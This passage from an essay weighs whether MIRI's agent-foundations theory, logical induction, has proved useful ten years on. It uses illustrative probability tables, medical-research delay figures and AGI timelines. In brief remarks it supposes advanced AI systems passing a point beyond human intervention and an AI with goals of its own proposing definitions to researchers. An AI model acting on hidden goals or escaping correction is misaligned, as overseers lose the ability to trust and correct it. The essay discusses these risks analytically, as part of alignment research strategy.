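These likelihoods are only illustrative, because nobody has records of 1,000 such programs. In the medical study, more than three quarters of the successful interventions took longer than ten years, and using 75 percent instead of 70 gives 8.1 percent. Software moves faster, which suggests a lower figure. The conclusion also depends heavily on the starting estimate, as the following table shows, with the figure for useless programs kept at 95 percent.

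| Starting estimate that the program is useful | If 95% of useful programs would show nothing by now | If 70% would | If 30% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 52.5% | 32.1% |

In 2016, one person might have given the program a 60 percent chance of proving useful and another 10 percent. After ten years without use, they will still have mostly the same disagreement, unless both think a useful program would probably have been used by now.

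If 30 of the 100 useful programs and 45 of the 900 useless ones show some use within ten years, then a program that does so has a 30/75, or 40 percent, chance of being useful. One clear practical success would therefore have raised Dewey's estimate fourfold, from 10 percent, while the absence of one lowers it by only about a quarter. He was sensible to look for applications to current systems, and the lack of them is disappointing but does not refute the program.

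A theory without applications should also lose less credit if nobody has seriously tried to apply it than if many engineers have tried and given up. Dewey acknowledged that there might be no precedents because nobody had made enough effort, and the effort in this case was small. When the reviews came out in 2016, Ramana Kumar was already leading a project to apply the HOL paper's method, but Soares reported that progress had been slow because HOL itself needed development first.

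### When a sound theory comes too late

Dewey's 10 percent assumed that the research would reach maturity. For the bet to succeed, the theory also has to mature before advanced AI arrives. If the chance of that were one in four, his 10 percent would become 2.5 percent, even if his opinion of the mathematics stayed the same.

In most fields, a late result loses its value gradually. In 2008 health economists at Brunel University and their colleagues estimated the return on British research into cardiovascular disease. Counting only health gains, they put it at about 9 percent a year, assuming a delay of 17 years between research and benefit. The return would have been 13 percent with a 10-year delay and 6 percent with a 25-year delay. Patients who fall ill later can still benefit, so even the slow research was worth doing.

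The value of a theory of alignment may fall much more suddenly. MIRI and Dewey both thought that for some advanced systems there will be a point after which people can no longer intervene. A theory that arrives after that point cannot be used to correct the system, however good it is. If early advanced systems turn out to be easy to correct or replace, a late theory could still improve their successors, so it would lose most of its value but perhaps not all.

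The median MIRI researcher in the autumn 2023 poll expected artificial general intelligence in 2032, sixteen years after logical induction. In the medical study, a quarter of successful interventions arrived within 14 years and half within 24, so about 30 percent arrived within 16 years if arrivals were spread evenly between those dates. If logical induction followed the same pattern, even someone certain in 2016 that it would one day be useful should have expected about a 70 percent chance that it would come too late. That chance is higher now, because ten of the sixteen years have passed without a use.

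MIRI bet that people need a theory before they can safely build advanced AI, and that they could have one in time. The bet can therefore fail even if every theorem is correct and the theory would eventually have helped. If advanced AI arrives without the theory and goes well, MIRI was wrong about the need. If it goes badly for lack of the theory, MIRI was right about the need but still lost the bet. When MIRI's leaders stopped supporting the work in 2024, the reason they gave was that the theory was unlikely to be ready in time.

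The deadline is also the best argument for having started early. One commenter on the 2016 review accepted that research on systems far ahead of current ones is harder to ground, because researchers can't yet see those systems. But if a lot of later work will depend on the theory, someone has to begin before the systems exist. By the time researchers can see exactly which theory they need, they may no longer have ten or twenty years to develop it.

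### Could anything change the schedule?

A slowdown in AI development would postpone the deadline, but a short one would help a slow theory very little. On the medical figures, one extra year would raise the share of successful ideas that arrive in time from 30 percent to about 32.5 percent. Ten extra years would move the deadline to 2042, 26 years after logical induction, and raise the share to only slightly more than half.

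The extra time helps only if researchers use it to make progress on alignment, and even rapid progress doesn't help if it comes too late. After MIRI announced its new strategy, a commenter argued for maximising the length of a delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insight into alignment. The commenter thought that working for a pause alone makes sense only if the pause is nearly total and indefinite, and saw no clear way to get one without far wider agreement about the danger.

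AI systems that write mathematical proofs might shorten the delay by speeding up the research. The work consists largely of definitions and theorems, and an AI assistant that could prove or refute a conjecture overnight would let a small group explore many more ideas. The reader who drafted an open letter for the team in 2024 was thinking of this possibility. No open problem from MIRI's agenda is yet known to have been solved this way.

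How much a fast prover could speed up the research depends on which part of the work takes the time. Soares and Yudkowsky both thought the proofs were less difficult than finding the right question or the simple idea at the core of an answer. If they are right, a fast prover speeds up the easier part of the research and leaves the harder part mostly unchanged.

Trust is also a bigger problem for some parts of the work than for others. MIRI deliberately picked problems that people could not safely hand to a machine before solving them. People can safely delegate a proof, because a simple program can check it line by line, but they can't safely delegate a definition. For instance, a machine could verify the proof that no efficient trader exploits the prices of the logical induction algorithm, but it could not verify that freedom from exploitation is the right requirement for a reasoner. People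 would have to judge that themselves, and if the AI system proposing the definition had goals of its own, they would be relying on their judgement where it is weakest.

AI systems that can do research in mathematics can probably also help design better AI systems, which brings the deadline closer. Agent foundations gains only if its progress speeds up more than AI progress in general. That seems unlikely without a deliberate choice to favor it, since far more people and money are available for using AI to improve AI.

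Ioannidis's figures suggest that involving companies in the original research might also shorten the delay. Company involvement at that stage was the strongest predictor of whether one of the 101 promises reached a randomised trial. Companies seemed to develop work they had been involved in from the start, and rarely picked up other people's discoveries. They may have joined the most promising projects, so their involvement need not have caused the success. Still, MIRI worked apart from the laboratories that build AI systems, and on this evidence its results would probably have gone unused for a long time even if they were good.

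### What ten years can settle

Ten years is ample time to find out whether the mathematics is correct. An outside reviewer found errors in one MIRI paper within months of its release, and Jessica Taylor filled the gaps. The grain of truth result went most of a decade before Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues fully stated and proved it. Ten years is also enough to see whether a result was new and whether anyone outside the original group built on it.

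Uptake is a better test of a theory than the difficulty of its proofs. In the discussion of the 2016 review, one participant said that Open Philanthropy had mostly measured how impressive the theorems were, whereas the value of MIRI's work lay in building a theory. Another replied that the reviewers had examined the theory too, since several asked whether the definitions fitted the problem they were meant to solve. This participant thought a definition must be judged both by what people manage to prove with it and by its relevance to the original question. Later work can show within ten years what people can prove with a definition, but it shows whether the definition is relevant only when someone uses the theory for its intended purpose.

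Some of MIRI's forecasts can also be checked now. Soares was more hopeful than Open Philanthropy's advisers that basic research could change the kind of AI people build, on the scale of the move from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning. Agent foundations has not produced such a shift, and on this point the advisers' doubts have held up better than his hopes.

Ten years of results can't show whether anyone needs the theory. MIRI's claim concerns systems smarter than people, so success in aligning weaker systems without a theory is only indirect evidence against it. Failures in weaker systems don't establish it either, because better training or closer monitoring may fix them. If a developer traced a fault in a real system to bad reasoning under logical uncertainty and fixed it with an idea from logical induction, that would support MIRI's case more than any further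 theorem.

Time alone won't produce a case like that. Dewey concluded in 2017 that funders should support enough of the research to keep gathering evidence about whether it applied to advanced AI, and to give other AI researchers a chance to come across it and be persuaded. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this. He was unsure about funding more, because other safety research did more to bring new people into the field but hardly anyone else would fund this kind. The former team has been looking for money since 2024, which leaves its members less time to try the theory on real systems.
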